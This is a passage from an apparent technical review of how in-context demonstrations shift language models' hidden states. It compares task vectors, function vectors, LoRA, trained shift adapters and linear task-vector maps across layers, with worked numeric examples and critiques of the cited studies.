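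How the vectors were built may explain some of this. A hidden state is a running sum, so the shift after layer 20 already includes what the demonstrations changed in layers 1 to 19. Suppose a model has three layers and the demonstrations add 1 along some direction in each layer. The average shifts after the three layers are then 1, 2 and 3. Adding each shift after its layer produces a total of 6 instead of 3, unless the layers compensate. Halving all three vectors gives the right total at the end but only half the right amount after the first layer. One multiplier for all layers can't fix this, and subtracting the vectors has the same problem in reverse.

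A similar difficulty is that Gröger and colleagues measured the shift at the last token but added it to and subtracted it from every token. Their LoRA results suggest that this matters. When they subtracted LoRA's shared component, estimated at the last token, from every token, LoRA kept 61% of its gain on 17 tasks. When they instead subtracted one average from the last token and another from the earlier tokens, it kept 84%.

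LoRA also had an advantage in the comparison of shared components. Its shared component is a separate vector for each weight matrix that LoRA changes, so it doesn't count earlier layers twice. The gap between 87% and 64% on the traits therefore reflects how the vectors were built as well as any real difference between LoRA and demonstrations. If the vectors were built better, a constant shift might reproduce more of the demonstrations' benefit than these experiments show.

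### A constant vector that works better

Gröger and colleagues also trained a constant shift directly. Their "shift adapter" is one learned vector per layer, added to every token's hidden state for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, it reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unmodified models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapter has about 43,000 trained parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

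In the runs with demonstrations, the trained shift raised the score by 0.57 on the traits and 0.91 on the transformations, far more than the demonstrations did. It fell well short of LoRA only on the maps (0.68 against 0.87). So a constant vector is strong enough for these behaviours, even for a transformation such as returning the last word, where the answer differs from input to input.

But the trained shift points in a different direction from the demonstrations' shared component. On the traits and transformations, the median cosine between the two stayed between 0.00 and 0.03 at every depth, which is about as close to zero as the cosine between two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

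This comparison is not quite fair either, because the method adds the trained vector at one layer, while the demonstrations' shared component has built up over all the layers so far. It makes more sense to compare the total change that each method causes in the hidden state. About nine tenths of the way through the network, the cosine between these changes reached 0.47 on the traits and 0.51 on the transformations. On the standard tasks, the cosine between the changes from LoRA and from the demonstrations rose from 0.00 in the first tenth of the layers to 0.74 in the last tenth. The methods therefore change the hidden state differently in the early layers. Any two methods that lead the model to the same answers should agree somewhat near the output.

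Gröger and colleagues found a clearer difference between the two vectors in OLMo-2-7B. They tried to make an early checkpoint, trained on 105 billion tokens, answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai, and counted a system as a success if most of the answers used it. Over three repetitions, two demonstrations in the prompt succeeded for 17 to 21 systems, a trained constant shift for 38 to 41, and the demonstrations' shared component for none. A shift trained starting from that component succeeded for 24 to 33 systems, fewer than one trained starting from zero.

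The multiplier doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. On 500 concepts from the AxBench benchmark, Gröger and colleagues took the average shift from prompts with four examples, kept only its direction in each layer, and set its length to a fraction of the typical hidden state's length in that layer. At the best fraction, the average shift scored 0.17 out of 2 in Gemma-2-2B, while the trained shift scored 0.87. They didn't score the prompts with examples in this comparison, so we can't tell from it what share of the examples' benefit the average shift recovers.

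### Separating the demonstrations from the longer prompt

Even when the shift looks constant, the task may not be the reason. On the 17 tasks, the average cosine between LoRA's shift for each input and the shared component was 0.91, so LoRA seems to move all inputs in nearly the same direction. But when Gröger and colleagues gave a LoRA random weights, so that it had learned nothing, the cosine was still 0.84. The hidden states for different inputs have a large part in common, and any fixed matrix turns that part into a common shift.

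Demonstrations have an obvious side effect of this kind, which is that they make the prompt longer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, measured it in 12 open models that had to sort Ukrainian news into seven topics. The prompts with demonstrations were five to eight times as long as those without. Ovcharov ran each model on the bare query, on the query with demonstrations, and on the query with random text of the same length in their place. The measure of change was the cosine distance from the zero-shot state:

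distance = 1 − cos(h_ZS, h).

In Llama 3.3 70B, the distance was 0.319 with demonstrations and 0.252 with random text, which is 79% as large. In Granite 3.1 8B, the distances were 0.610 and 0.087, or 14%. Ovcharov reports a range of 14% to 79% across models and attributes that share of the shift to prompt length. In the published distances, however, the lowest value is 11%, for Qwen3 32B, and the median is 22%. Only three of the 12 models are above 40%, so prompt length is a modest problem in most models but a serious one in some.

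These percentages are ratios of distances, not shares of the shift itself. Suppose the zero-shot state is (1,0), random text moves it to (1,1), and demonstrations move it to (1,−1). Both new states are at a cosine distance of 0.29 from the old one, so the method would attribute 100% of the change to length. But the new states are at right angles to each other, so the demonstrations' content makes a large difference.

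A better version of the control would subtract the states before averaging, and use

h_ICL(x) − h_random(x)

in place of h_ICL(x) − h_ZS(x). Any measurement of the shared component needs something like this, because prompt length is the same for all queries with the same demonstrations. Its effect on the hidden state may therefore be nearly the same for all of them too, and would then go straight into the average.

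For example, suppose the longer prompt shifts every query by (4,0), and the content of the demonstrations shifts half of the queries by a further (0,1) and the other half by (0,−1). The total shifts are then (4,1) and (4,−1). Their average, (4,0), accounts for 16/17 (94%) of their squared length, so by that measure the shift is almost constant. Subtracting the effect of random text, which is (4,0) here, leaves (0,1) and (0,−1). These average to zero, so the queries share none of the shift due to content.

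Gröger and colleagues control for the size of their vectors by using random vectors of equal norm, but this doesn't remove the effect of prompt length from the shared component. Adding the shared component to a bare query may therefore also add the effect of a long prompt to a short one, and subtracting it may remove that effect from a prompt that is long. Either could disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the task.

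Random text is an imperfect control because, as Ovcharov points out, it differs from demonstrations in grammar and predictability as well as content. Demonstrations with shuffled answers, like those Todd and colleagues use, could serve as a second control. Comparing real demonstrations with both controls would show how much of the shift comes from length, how much from seeing relevant text, and how much from the rule.

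Ovcharov also subtracted the random-text distance and tested whether the remainder predicts how much a model gains from demonstrations. The rank correlation was 0.65 across ten models and 0.50 without Granite. Ovcharov reports a correlation of 0.20 for the uncorrected distance and concludes that the correction reverses the result. But the rank correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.4 for the uncorrected distance, so the correction seems to strengthen a weak relation that was already positive. With ten models, neither number is precise.

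### Predicting the shift from the query

If the shift varies, the next possibility is that it varies in a simple way. Kwon and colleagues tested this with their Linear Task Vector, which predicts the shift for a query from the query's own zero-shot state. They work only with the last token's state after the final layer. They take 256 queries without their answers and run the model on each, once alone and once after 30 demonstrations. The zero-shot states become the columns of a matrix H, and the shifts become the columns of a matrix Y. Ridge regression then gives the map directly, without any gradual training:

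W = Y Hᵀ (H Hᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the penalty on large entries. For a new query, they add W h_ZS(x) to h_ZS(x) and apply the unembedding. This takes one matrix multiplication and almost no extra time.

Kwon and colleagues aim to match the probabilities that the model gives with demonstrations, and they measure the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Only the unembedding and the softmax come after the final state, so states that are close together give similar probabilities. They prove that the divergence is at most a constant times the root-mean-square distance between the predicted and the real ICL states, so they fit the states by least squares.

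They compare probabilities and score accuracy only among the labels that the task allows. A constant vector therefore can't improve accuracy just by raising the label words above the rest of the vocabulary, which is one of the easiest things for it to do. On SST-2, a bare query to Llama 3.1 8B already scored 86.8% by this method, about the same as the best score from Choraria and colleagues' constant vector with the closely related Llama 3 8B.

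Kwon and colleagues also fitted a constant vector to the same 256 queries. The least-squares constant is the average shift, so this directly tests a constant shift at its measured length. They compared it with the linear map and with small neural networks that also predict the shift from the zero-shot state. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on eight classification tasks, and the divergence where they report it for this comparison.

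| Method | Accuracy (%) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 63.5 | |
| Average shift added | 55.7 | 0.694 |
| Linear map | 75.2 | 0.147 |
| Two-layer network | 77.7 | 0.132 |
| 16-layer network | 79.4 | |
| 30 demonstrations | 82.7 | |

The query-dependent map beats the constant vector by almost 20 points. Adding the average shift was worse than adding nothing.

Adding the average effect of helpful demonstrations to every query can make a model's answers worse. Suppose a model classifies two film reviews, one good and one bad, and we subtract its score for "negative" from its score for "positive". Without demonstrations, the difference is 1 for the good review and −1 for the bad one. With demonstrations, the differences are 4 and −8, so the model is right both times but more confident. The shifts are 3 and −7, which average −2. Adding −2 to the zero-shot differences gives −1 and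 −3, so the model now calls both reviews negative. A linear rule, five times the zero-shot difference minus 2, gives the correct shifts of 3 and −7.

This is strong evidence against a constant shift at the final layer, at least for choosing among labels. It doesn't rule out a constant shift in the middle of the network, where later layers still process the vector. It also fits with Gröger and colleagues' partial success on standard tasks, because they could shrink the vector to a twentieth of its length.

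Kwon and colleagues report as their headline result that the linear map improves average accuracy by 9.2%. That figure is its lead in percentage points over the best earlier method they tested, and it comes from one model, Llama 2 13B (79.5% against 70.2%). On the other four models, the lead was between 2.9 and 7.9 points. For these comparisons, they ran Li and colleagues' method with its default settings. When they tuned that method as its developers intended, it beat the linear map on both Llama 2 models (by 6.1 points on the smaller one and 1.0 on the larger) and lost on the other three.

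The map's accuracy is weaker evidence about how demonstrations work inside the model, because a matrix fitted to reproduce the ICL state can act as a classifier. If the zero-shot state contains information that distinguishes a good review from a bad one, the matrix can use it to push the model towards the right label. This would work even if the model itself uses demonstrations in a way that is nothing like a matrix multiplication.

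An experiment with two models supports this reading. Kwon and colleagues fitted a linear map from the zero-shot states of Qwen2.5-7B to the token scores that Qwen2.5-72B gave with demonstrations. The map raised the 7B model's average accuracy to 80.0%, compared with 73.6% for a map fitted to the 7B model's own shifts. On TREC, where the 72B model did worse with demonstrations than the 7B model, accuracy dropped from 84.3% to 71.2%. So a linear map from a model's zero-shot states can give it both the benefits and the mistakes of a shift that demonstrations never caused in that model.

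The shift also changes as the model writes its answer. For tasks with longer answers, Kwon and colleagues fitted the map just before the first answer token, then applied it before every token. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, this lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 22.3% without demonstrations to 1.6%. When they fitted one map to the shifts at all the answer's tokens, accuracy rose to 28.6%, still far below the 49.7% the model reached with demonstrations in the prompt.

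## At which layers does the additive picture hold?

Kwon and colleagues' results are evidence against a constant shift after the final layer, where no later layers remain to process an added vector. The additive picture may still hold at earlier layers.

### What a constant shift can do after the last layer

Adding a constant shift v to the final hidden state changes the score of each token w by u_w · v, where u_w is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. At this depth, a constant shift therefore changes each token's score by a fixed amount that is the same for every query.

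Most models also normalise the state just before the unembedding. Llama models divide the whole state by its typical size and multiply each number in it by a learned constant. The constants are the same for every query, so they only change the values in the table. The typical size depends on the query, but dividing by it divides every token's score by the same positive number, which can change how confident the model is but not which token scores highest.

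A fixed table is sometimes enough, for example when the model is biased towards one of two labels and only the threshold between them has to move.

A fixed table of score adjustments can fail on antonyms whatever its values. If the model tends to repeat the query, the table would have to raise the score of "cold" relative to "hot" when the query is "hot" and lower it when the query is "cold", so no fixed table could correct both answers. Reversing the sign of the difference between the two scores would correct both, but this rescales the difference instead of adding a fixed amount to it.

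Moving the threshold between labels is a familiar repair, which researchers who use in-context learning for classification call calibration. They estimate the probability the model assigns to each label regardless of the query, then divide the label's probability by that estimate. Because scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, this subtracts a fixed number from each label's score. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes one such method as rotating the boundary between two labels, because it works with probabilities, where dividing by different constants tilts the line along which the labels tie. In logarithms, the same division moves that line sideways.

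*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that many calibration methods can only move the threshold between labels. In one example, a model gets 30% of two-label questions right, and moving the threshold raises this to 50% at most. Learning a scale as well as a threshold raises it to 80%, because a negative scale reverses the model's ranking of the labels. On SST-5, a sentiment task with five grades, Qwen2-7B with eight demonstrations reached about 25% with the earlier calibration methods and 44% with learned scales. These experiments correct a model that already has demonstrations in its prompt, so they show the limits of a fixed bias but not what the demonstrations add.

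Demonstrations can also bias a model towards certain labels. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that models favour the label that occurs most often among the demonstrations and the label that comes last. If the same demonstrations precede every query, much of this bias is probably part of the average shift. That may be one reason adding the average shift lowered accuracy in Kwon and colleagues' experiment.

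### Why extracted vectors stop working in late layers

Hendel and colleagues overwrote the arrow's state at different layers. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in three LLaMA models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, even though the models differ in depth.

When the arrow's state is overwritten, accuracy must fall in the late layers. The arrow's state after the last layer fully determines the prediction, so a state saved from a prompt about plums would make the model give the colour of plums whatever the query was. In the first few layers, the arrow's state may not yet contain information about the task. Accuracy peaks where the state already specifies the task and enough layers remain to apply it to the real query. The variation in accuracy across layers is therefore mainly evidence about when the task reaches the last token.

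Function vectors also fail when added in the late layers, even though adding them leaves the zero-shot state in place. Todd and colleagues found this failure across tasks, model families and sizes from 6 to 70 billion parameters, and concluded that the vectors trigger nonlinear computation in later layers rather than acting only linearly. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* reports a similar pattern, with accuracy stable in the early layers, peaking about a third of the way through the layers and then dropping sharply.

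Another possible explanation for the drop is that a function vector is the wrong vector to add at a late layer. It consists mostly of outputs from heads in the early and middle layers, and it stays the same whichever layer the experimenter adds it to. The real shift in a late layer also includes everything that the layers in between have computed from those outputs.

For example, suppose that in layer 10 the demonstrations add (1,0) to the last token's state, whatever the query. In layer 20, an MLP responds to that shift by adding (0,5), also whatever the query, and the unembedding uses only the second coordinate. The total shift is then the same for every query at each layer. It is (1,0) from layer 10 to layer 19 and (1,5) from layer 20 on. Adding (1,0) to the zero-shot state at layer 15 reproduces the demonstrations' effect on the output, because layer 20 still responds to it. Adding (1,0)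 at layer 25 has no effect on the output, but adding (1,5) there reproduces the full effect. The late drop in this network is therefore not evidence against a fixed shift.

To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would have to match the vector to the layer:

1. For each layer, average the shift at the last token over one set of queries.
2. Run the model on new queries without demonstrations, and add that layer's average shift once, at its measured length.
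3. Repeat the run, but add each query's own shift instead.

Adding a query's own shift makes the last token's state identical to its ICL state. If the model still does worse than with demonstrations, the rest of their effect must come through other tokens, such as the demonstration tokens, which later layers can no longer attend to. The difference between the second and third steps is the performance lost by treating the shift as constant at that layer.

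After the last layer, adding each query's own shift reproduces the ICL prediction exactly, so Kwon and colleagues' results already give the loss from using a fixed shift there instead: 27 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating the comparison at each earlier layer would show where that loss begins.

### Classes separate before they align with the answers

Measurements of how hidden states change with depth provide indirect evidence. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, studied the last token's state in seven models on six classification tasks. They measured two properties after every layer:

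- Separability is how well a simple linear classifier, trained on some of the states, can sort the others by their correct label.
- Alignment is how well the hidden states match the directions that the unembedding uses for the labels. For film reviews, the direction that matters most is u_pos − u_neg, the difference between the rows for "positive" and "negative".

Yang and colleagues prove that a model's accuracy can't exceed the best possible separability of the classes. Accuracy reaches that limit if the classes separate along the label direction and no other word outscores the labels.

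In Llama 2 70B with eight demonstrations, separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off. Alignment stayed low until the middle layers and then rose steeply. Without demonstrations, separability was almost as high, although accuracy was about 80 points lower. The hidden states already separated the classes, so the demonstrations mainly helped turn that separation into correct answers. Going from 4 to 24 demonstrations hardly changed separability but steadily improved alignment. Replacing the labels with symbols such as "@" and "#" weakened the rise in alignment and lowered accuracy.

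Yang and colleagues don't use these measurements to test for a constant shift, but some can serve that purpose. One measure of alignment is the accuracy they get by applying the unembedding directly to an intermediate state. A constant shift can improve this accuracy, for instance by raising the scores of all the labels above those of the rest of the vocabulary. Their other alignment measures depend only on differences between hidden states, so a constant shift can't change them. These include the directions in which the states vary most, the share of the variation along the label direction, and the distance between the class averages relative to the spread.

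Adding the same vector to every state leaves the differences between them unchanged. But the measures of these differences rise steeply from the middle layers on with demonstrations, and much less without them. The shift in those layers must therefore vary from query to query. The measurements don't show by how much, because even a small variation could matter if it lies along the label direction.

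Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and the second is the score of "positive" minus the score of "negative". Without demonstrations, a good review has the state (3,0) and a bad one (−3,0). The first coordinate separates the classes, but the unembedding scores both labels equally because the second coordinate is 0 for both reviews. With demonstrations, the states are (3,2) and (−3,−2), so the model gets both right. The shifts are (0,2) and (0,−2), which average to zero. Adding a constant vector at this depth would change both second coordinates by the same amount, so it couldn't make the model label both reviews correctly.

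A constant vector added in the middle layers could still produce a shift that varies with the query in the late layers. For example, a third coordinate could act as a switch that, when positive, makes a later MLP add two thirds of the first coordinate to the second. The same vector turns on the switch for every review, but the MLP then adds 2 for the good review and −2 for the bad one.

Yang and colleagues also removed particular attention heads to see which ones produce separability and which produce alignment. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Induction heads attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, which in these prompts are the demonstrations' labels. Removing the top tenth of the previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 33.1% and greatly reduced separability. Removing the top tenth of the induction heads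 lowered accuracy to 2.5% and severely reduced alignment, but left separability largely intact. Removing the same number of random heads had almost no effect (accuracy was 79.1%).

Guessing among the labels would give an accuracy far above 2.5%, so without its induction heads the model must have mostly stopped answering with labels. A constant vector could supply the part of the heads' contribution that gets the model to answer with a label. Yang and colleagues built a task vector from the induction heads' outputs, and adding it at layer 30 of Llama 2 70B's 80 layers raised zero-shot accuracy substantially.

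*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes attention heads that keep the hidden state within the space of the task's label words from heads that rotate it towards the correct label and away from the wrong ones. Keeping the state in that space could require nearly the same shift for every query, but the rotation depends on which label is correct, so a constant vector can't reproduce it after the last layer.

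Choraria and colleagues repeated the analysis of separability and alignment on Llama 3 8B and found the same order, with separability peaking in the early to middle layers and alignment sharpening only in the final ones. They also saw the likely next tokens narrow to the label set in late layers, with two, four and six labels. Unlike the changes in directional alignment, this narrowing could come from a constant shift, even at the end of the network.

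Alignment stops improving before the output. Yang and colleagues found that the accuracy of the direct readout on SST-2 dipped slightly in the last few layers of Llama 2 70B. Those layers filtered out some label-related directions and brought back unrelated words.

### Training a vector for each layer

If function vectors fail in late layers because they are the wrong vectors, a better vector should work there. In a later paper, *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, much of the same group (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent to find one. For a given layer, they trained a single vector to make the model answer correctly when added to the last token's state, with no demonstrations in the prompt. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, on seven datasets: capitals, capitalisation, antonyms and four classification tasks.

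The table compares average accuracies (in per cent) with those of function vectors and of states extracted from prompts with a different query. With eight demonstrations, the model scored just under 80%.

| Where they changed the state | Extracted state | Function vector | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8 | 37.3 | 83.5 |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2 | 6.1 | 82.4 |
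| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0 | 31.9 | 86.4 |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2 | 0.4 | 51.4 |

The second row supports the idea that each layer needs its own vector. When Yang and colleagues added the same function vector at every fourth layer, accuracy dropped from 37.3% to 6.1%. Learned vectors, trained separately for each layer, did almost as well as a single learned vector. But the function vector's accuracy may have dropped simply because its copies add up in the running sum and their total was too large.

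When Yang and colleagues added a vector at one layer at a time, the learned vectors matched or beat the demonstrations in the early layers. Accuracy fell with depth, but the learned vectors still had a clear effect in the late layers, where function vectors and extracted states failed. Yang and colleagues conclude that there is no depth beyond which a model can't use an injected vector. They define the extracted-state vector as another query's ICL state minus the current query's zero-shot state, so adding it replaces the current state with the other query's, as Hendel and colleagues did. Its failure in the late layers is therefore not evidence about the mean shift.

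The learned vectors weaken Todd and colleagues' argument because they show that late layers can respond to a suitable added vector. They are weaker evidence that demonstrations add such a vector, because Yang and colleagues trained them on correct answers and nothing in that training makes them resemble the average shift. Four of the seven datasets are also classification tasks, where adding a fixed amount to the scores of a few labels can help a lot, so an average over all seven could stay well above zero even if late vectors failed on antonyms.

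Label words matter when a vector is used on a new task. Yang and colleagues trained a vector on SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and added it at the middle layer on the other six datasets. It scored 46.2% on RTE, which shares the labels "true" and "false" with SNLI, and at most 1.3% on the rest. RTE has only two labels, so 46.2% is about what guessing would achieve. The vector seems to have made the model answer "true" or "false" without helping it choose between them.

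### Rotation and scaling

Yang and colleagues then studied what the remaining layers do to an injected vector. They added many slightly altered copies of a learned vector θ to SST-2 prompts, recorded how each one changed the final hidden state, and fitted a matrix W so that

change in the final state ≈ Wθ.

Any such matrix can be split into a stretch, which lengthens or shortens a vector along certain directions, followed by a rotation. Suppose the unembedding gives the labels higher scores when a vector points along (0,1), and an early vector is (3,0). Doubling its length gives (6,0), and a quarter turn then gives (0,6), which raises the labels' scores. A late vector that already points along (0,1) needs at most a change of length.

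In the models Yang and colleagues tested, the rotation was strongest for vectors added at early layers and weakened with depth, leaving the stretch as the main effect. When they applied the unembedding directly to early-layer vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, they got tokens unrelated to the task, but applying the fitted rotation first gave task-related words. Late-layer vectors gave such words without the rotation.

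Part of this trend is inevitable. The running sum carries an injected vector forward unchanged, and the remaining layers only add to it. After the last layer nothing more is added, so W must be the identity matrix, which neither rotates nor stretches. The depth at which the behaviour changes is more informative. Yang and colleagues added vectors at every second layer and found that those added up to about layer 18 influenced the intermediate readouts only several layers later, while those added from about layer 20 on influenced them immediately. The ICL states also become readable at about that depth. In the closely related Llama 3 8B, Choraria and colleagues got consistently useful average shifts from layer 20 on.

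Attention heads seem to do much of the converting. Yang and colleagues passed the learned vector through the value and output matrices of all later heads, summed the results, and injected the sum in place of the original vector. This recovered much of the gain in five of eight models. In all eight, removing the 10% of heads that relied most on the vector did far more damage than removing random heads. Many of these heads were in the layers just after the injection.

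Yang and colleagues describe the vector's path to the output as largely linear. If it were exactly linear, with one matrix W for all queries, adding a constant vector θ would shift the final state by the same Wθ for every query. The limits of a fixed table of bonuses would then apply at every layer, and no added vector could make the model answer both "hot" and "cold" correctly in the earlier example. That would be hard to reconcile with Todd and colleagues' results, where one vector favoured Pretoria for South Africa and Damascus for Syria.

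The test of linearity was narrower than this. Yang and colleagues used W to calculate a new vector that should raise the scores of both "positive" and "negative", and it worked about as well as the learned vector at most layers. This is good evidence that the push towards the label words propagates linearly. But that push is the same for every review, so the test doesn't show how an added vector might affect the choice between the two labels.

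### Early vectors that don't favour the answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) comes closer to the layer-matched test. At each layer, Nadaf subtracted the average zero-shot state from the average state with demonstrations, then added the difference back at that same layer. The experiments covered 12 tasks, with eight prompt wordings each, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

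These vectors tended to work best in early layers. In the 32-layer base version of Llama, the best layer averaged 6.5 for capitals and 11 for antonyms. This supports a roughly constant shift in the early layers more directly than the function-vector results do, because each of these vectors estimates the mean shift at its layer.

The test is still lenient because Nadaf tried strengths from 0.5 to 5 times the measured difference and reported the best combination of strength and layer. The prompts also name the task, as in "The capital of France is", so the vector doesn't have to supply the relation. Across the six models, the vectors' success correlated with zero-shot accuracy at 0.72 to 0.87, and Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has.

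Nadaf also applied the unembedding to the zero-shot states after each layer and checked whether the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. For capitals in base Llama, adding a vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, but this readout had the right answer in the top ten for at most 5.6% of countries at any layer. Nadaf counted a method as working if it exceeded 10%. Both the vector and the readout worked in 58 of 72 combinations of task and model, only the vector in 10, only the readout in 3, and neither in 1.

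Intermediate states might contain the answer in a form the unembedding can't decode. To test this, Nadaf trained a small neural network to find the answer in the zero-shot states, with a control on shuffled answers to rule out memorisation. The network succeeded in 5 of the 10 cases where only the vector had worked.

A more basic weakness of the main comparison is that the readout uses states from runs without the vector, so it doesn't show whether adding the vector makes the answer readable. Nadaf checked this separately and found a large difference between model families. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the vector for object colours raised the readout from 1.2% to 91.8%. In base Llama, the readout for capitals reached at most 7.8%. Nadaf suggests that vectors write the answer into the hidden state in Mistral, while in Llama and Gemma they change how later layers process it.

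The Llama figure is doubtful because the readout after the last layer is the model's own next-token prediction, and Llama names the right capital 88% of the time, so the capital should usually appear there. The mismatch probably arises because Nadaf accepted an answer anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the readout counts only one particular token in the next position. If so, the contrast with Mistral could come partly from how the two models split words into tokens.

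Nadaf also applied the unembedding directly to the vectors, a test that doesn't depend on that comparison. Even for vectors with more than 90% accuracy, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly unrelated word fragments, much like those for the early vectors of Yang and colleagues. So the vectors can't work by adding fixed amounts to the answers' scores, and later layers must convert them first. The vector for naming a word's first letter was a partial exception. In base Llama, about 82% of its highest-scoring tokens were relevant to the task, mainly single letters, but it didn't identify the right letter for a given word. No fixed vector could do that by itself, because the right letter changes with the word.

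## Which tasks can a single vector carry?

When later layers convert an added vector into an answer, the vector must contain enough information to identify the task. The model takes that information from several demonstrations, so how it combines them may limit which tasks one vector can carry.

### Adding up the demonstrations

Because *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* takes each function vector from a single prompt, it can show what each demonstration contributes. To isolate demonstration i, the experimenters let the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query, and compute the function vector again. This gives one partial vector v_i per demonstration. They then fit weights so that

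v ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + ... + w_n v_n,

where v is the function vector of the whole prompt. All the prompts in a batch share the same weights, so a weight belongs to a position in the prompt and not to a particular example.

The tests covered six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, ten word tasks such as capitals and past tenses, and prompts with 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the full vector and explained at least 87.5% of its variance.

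Some of this additivity is built in, because a head's output is already a weighted sum over tokens. But hiding every demonstration except one changes the softmax weights, so a close fit wasn't guaranteed. In a control experiment that used partial vectors from other prompts in the batch, the sum still explained roughly 70% to 80% of the variance. Most of the fit therefore reflects what the prompts have in common, and a smaller part depends on the particular demonstrations.

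Adding the sum to runs without demonstrations also restored most of the full vector's effect. In a small check with 20 demonstrations, two models and two tasks, accuracy with the sum was between 82% and 112% of accuracy with the full vector.

### Clear examples count for more

Five of the ten tasks mix clear demonstrations with ambiguous ones. In the past-tense task, "let → let" could mean either "give the past tense" or "copy the word", while "make → made" rules out copying. When three of the ten demonstrations were clear, the heads that make up the function vector in the small Gemma gave those three 61% of their attention to demonstrations. When the experimenters stopped the demonstrations from attending to one another, that figure dropped to 32%, close to the 30% expected if every demonstration got equal attention. On this task, the extra attention to clear demonstrations seems to depend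 mainly on comparing them with earlier ones. On other tasks, clear demonstrations got extra attention even without that comparison.

The fitted weights follow the same pattern. For five demonstrations, of which the second and fourth were clear, the weights were 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50 and −0.01. So the contributions are additive, but each one's weight depends on the rest of the prompt.

Whether the function vector also depends on the query matters more for a constant shift. The experimenters replaced either the demonstrations or the query word, but only when computing where the last token attends. On most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the demonstrations damaged the function vector more and moved attention from clear examples to ambiguous ones. Replacing the query mostly reduced the total attention to the demonstrations. The exception was capitalisation, where the query had more influence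 on which examples the heads preferred.

### Two kinds of additivity

The offset hypothesis holds that demonstrations add the same vector to every query's zero-shot state. This is independent of whether the total shift equals the sum of each demonstration's contribution. In linear attention, the contributions add up exactly, but each one changes with the query. Conversely, suppose a model adds a vector v to every query's state once two demonstrations agree on a rule, and adds nothing after only one. The shift from the pair is the same for every query, but the shifts from the two demonstrations taken separately sum to zero, not v.

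In *Batch-ICL*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024) rely only on the first kind. They run the model once for each demonstration, followed by the query, and save one layer's attention output at the last token. They then run the model on the query alone, replacing the corresponding output with the average of the saved ones. The order of the demonstrations therefore doesn't affect the answer, although it can in an ordinary prompt.

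With Llama 2 13B, this raised average accuracy on all five classification tasks tested, for instance from 63.8% to 69.7% on SST-2 and from 78.1% to 79.2% on RTE. Accuracy on some tasks was poor either way. On AG News, it rose from 30.5% to 31.4%, while guessing among the four topics would give 25%. The experiment suggests that a model can combine demonstrations it has processed separately, but it isn't evidence for a constant shift, because every run includes the query and the average can depend on it.

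### One demonstration in place of many

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) suggest why some tasks might not fit into one vector. They conjecture that an injected task vector acts as a single demonstration that the model forms by linearly combining the original ones.

Their mathematical results concern transformers with linear attention and no MLPs, trained on regression problems. Each task is a random matrix W, and each demonstration pairs an input x_i with the output y_i = W x_i. The prompt presents a demonstration as three tokens: x_i, an empty token that stands for the arrow, and y_i. Dong and colleagues prove that the training loss has solutions with zero gradient, or solutions arbitrarily close to this, in which the first layer does two things. It joins each x_i to its y_i, and it writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations into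 each arrow token:

x_tv = β_1 x_1 + ... + β_n x_n

y_tv = β_1 y_1 + ... + β_n y_n

The trained networks had weights close to this form, up to constant factors. Because W is linear, y_tv equals W x_tv, so the merged pair is itself a correct demonstration of the task.

Merging still loses information. From n separate demonstrations, the best single layer of this kind estimates the task, up to a constant, as

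W' = y_1 x_1ᵀ + ... + y_n x_nᵀ.

If the prompt contains only the query and the task vector, this sum has one term, the rank-1 matrix y_tv x_tvᵀ. Its prediction for a query x is y_tv times the number x_tv · x, so every prediction lies on the line through the origin and y_tv.

The task of swapping two coordinates can be demonstrated with (1,0) → (0,1) and (0,1) → (1,0). If the demonstrations are kept separate, W' has rows (0,1) and (1,0) and performs the swap exactly. If they are merged with equal weights, they become the single demonstration (1,1) → (1,1), and W' has a 1 in every position. This W' sends both (1,0) and (0,1) to (1,1), whose direction is halfway between those of the two right answers. Other weights don't help, because a single demonstration puts every output on one line through the origin, and (0,1) and (1,0) are not on the same line.

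Dong and colleagues generalize this to mappings that must work in both directions. If a rank-1 matrix sends x to y and y back to x, both outputs are on one line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c² and has to return x, so c is 1 or −1, and the matrix can only copy x or negate it.

A rank-1 matrix can therefore handle antonyms, unlike an exact offset, provided that the two words have opposite vectors.

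### Two-way tasks in language models

To test the prediction, Dong and colleagues built tasks that mix a mapping with its inverse, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C". They used Llama 7B with ten demonstrations, and overwrote the arrow's state as Hendel and colleagues do. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Mapping | Vector, forward only | Vector, inverse only | Vector, mixed | Demonstrations, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
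| Lower to upper case | 91 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
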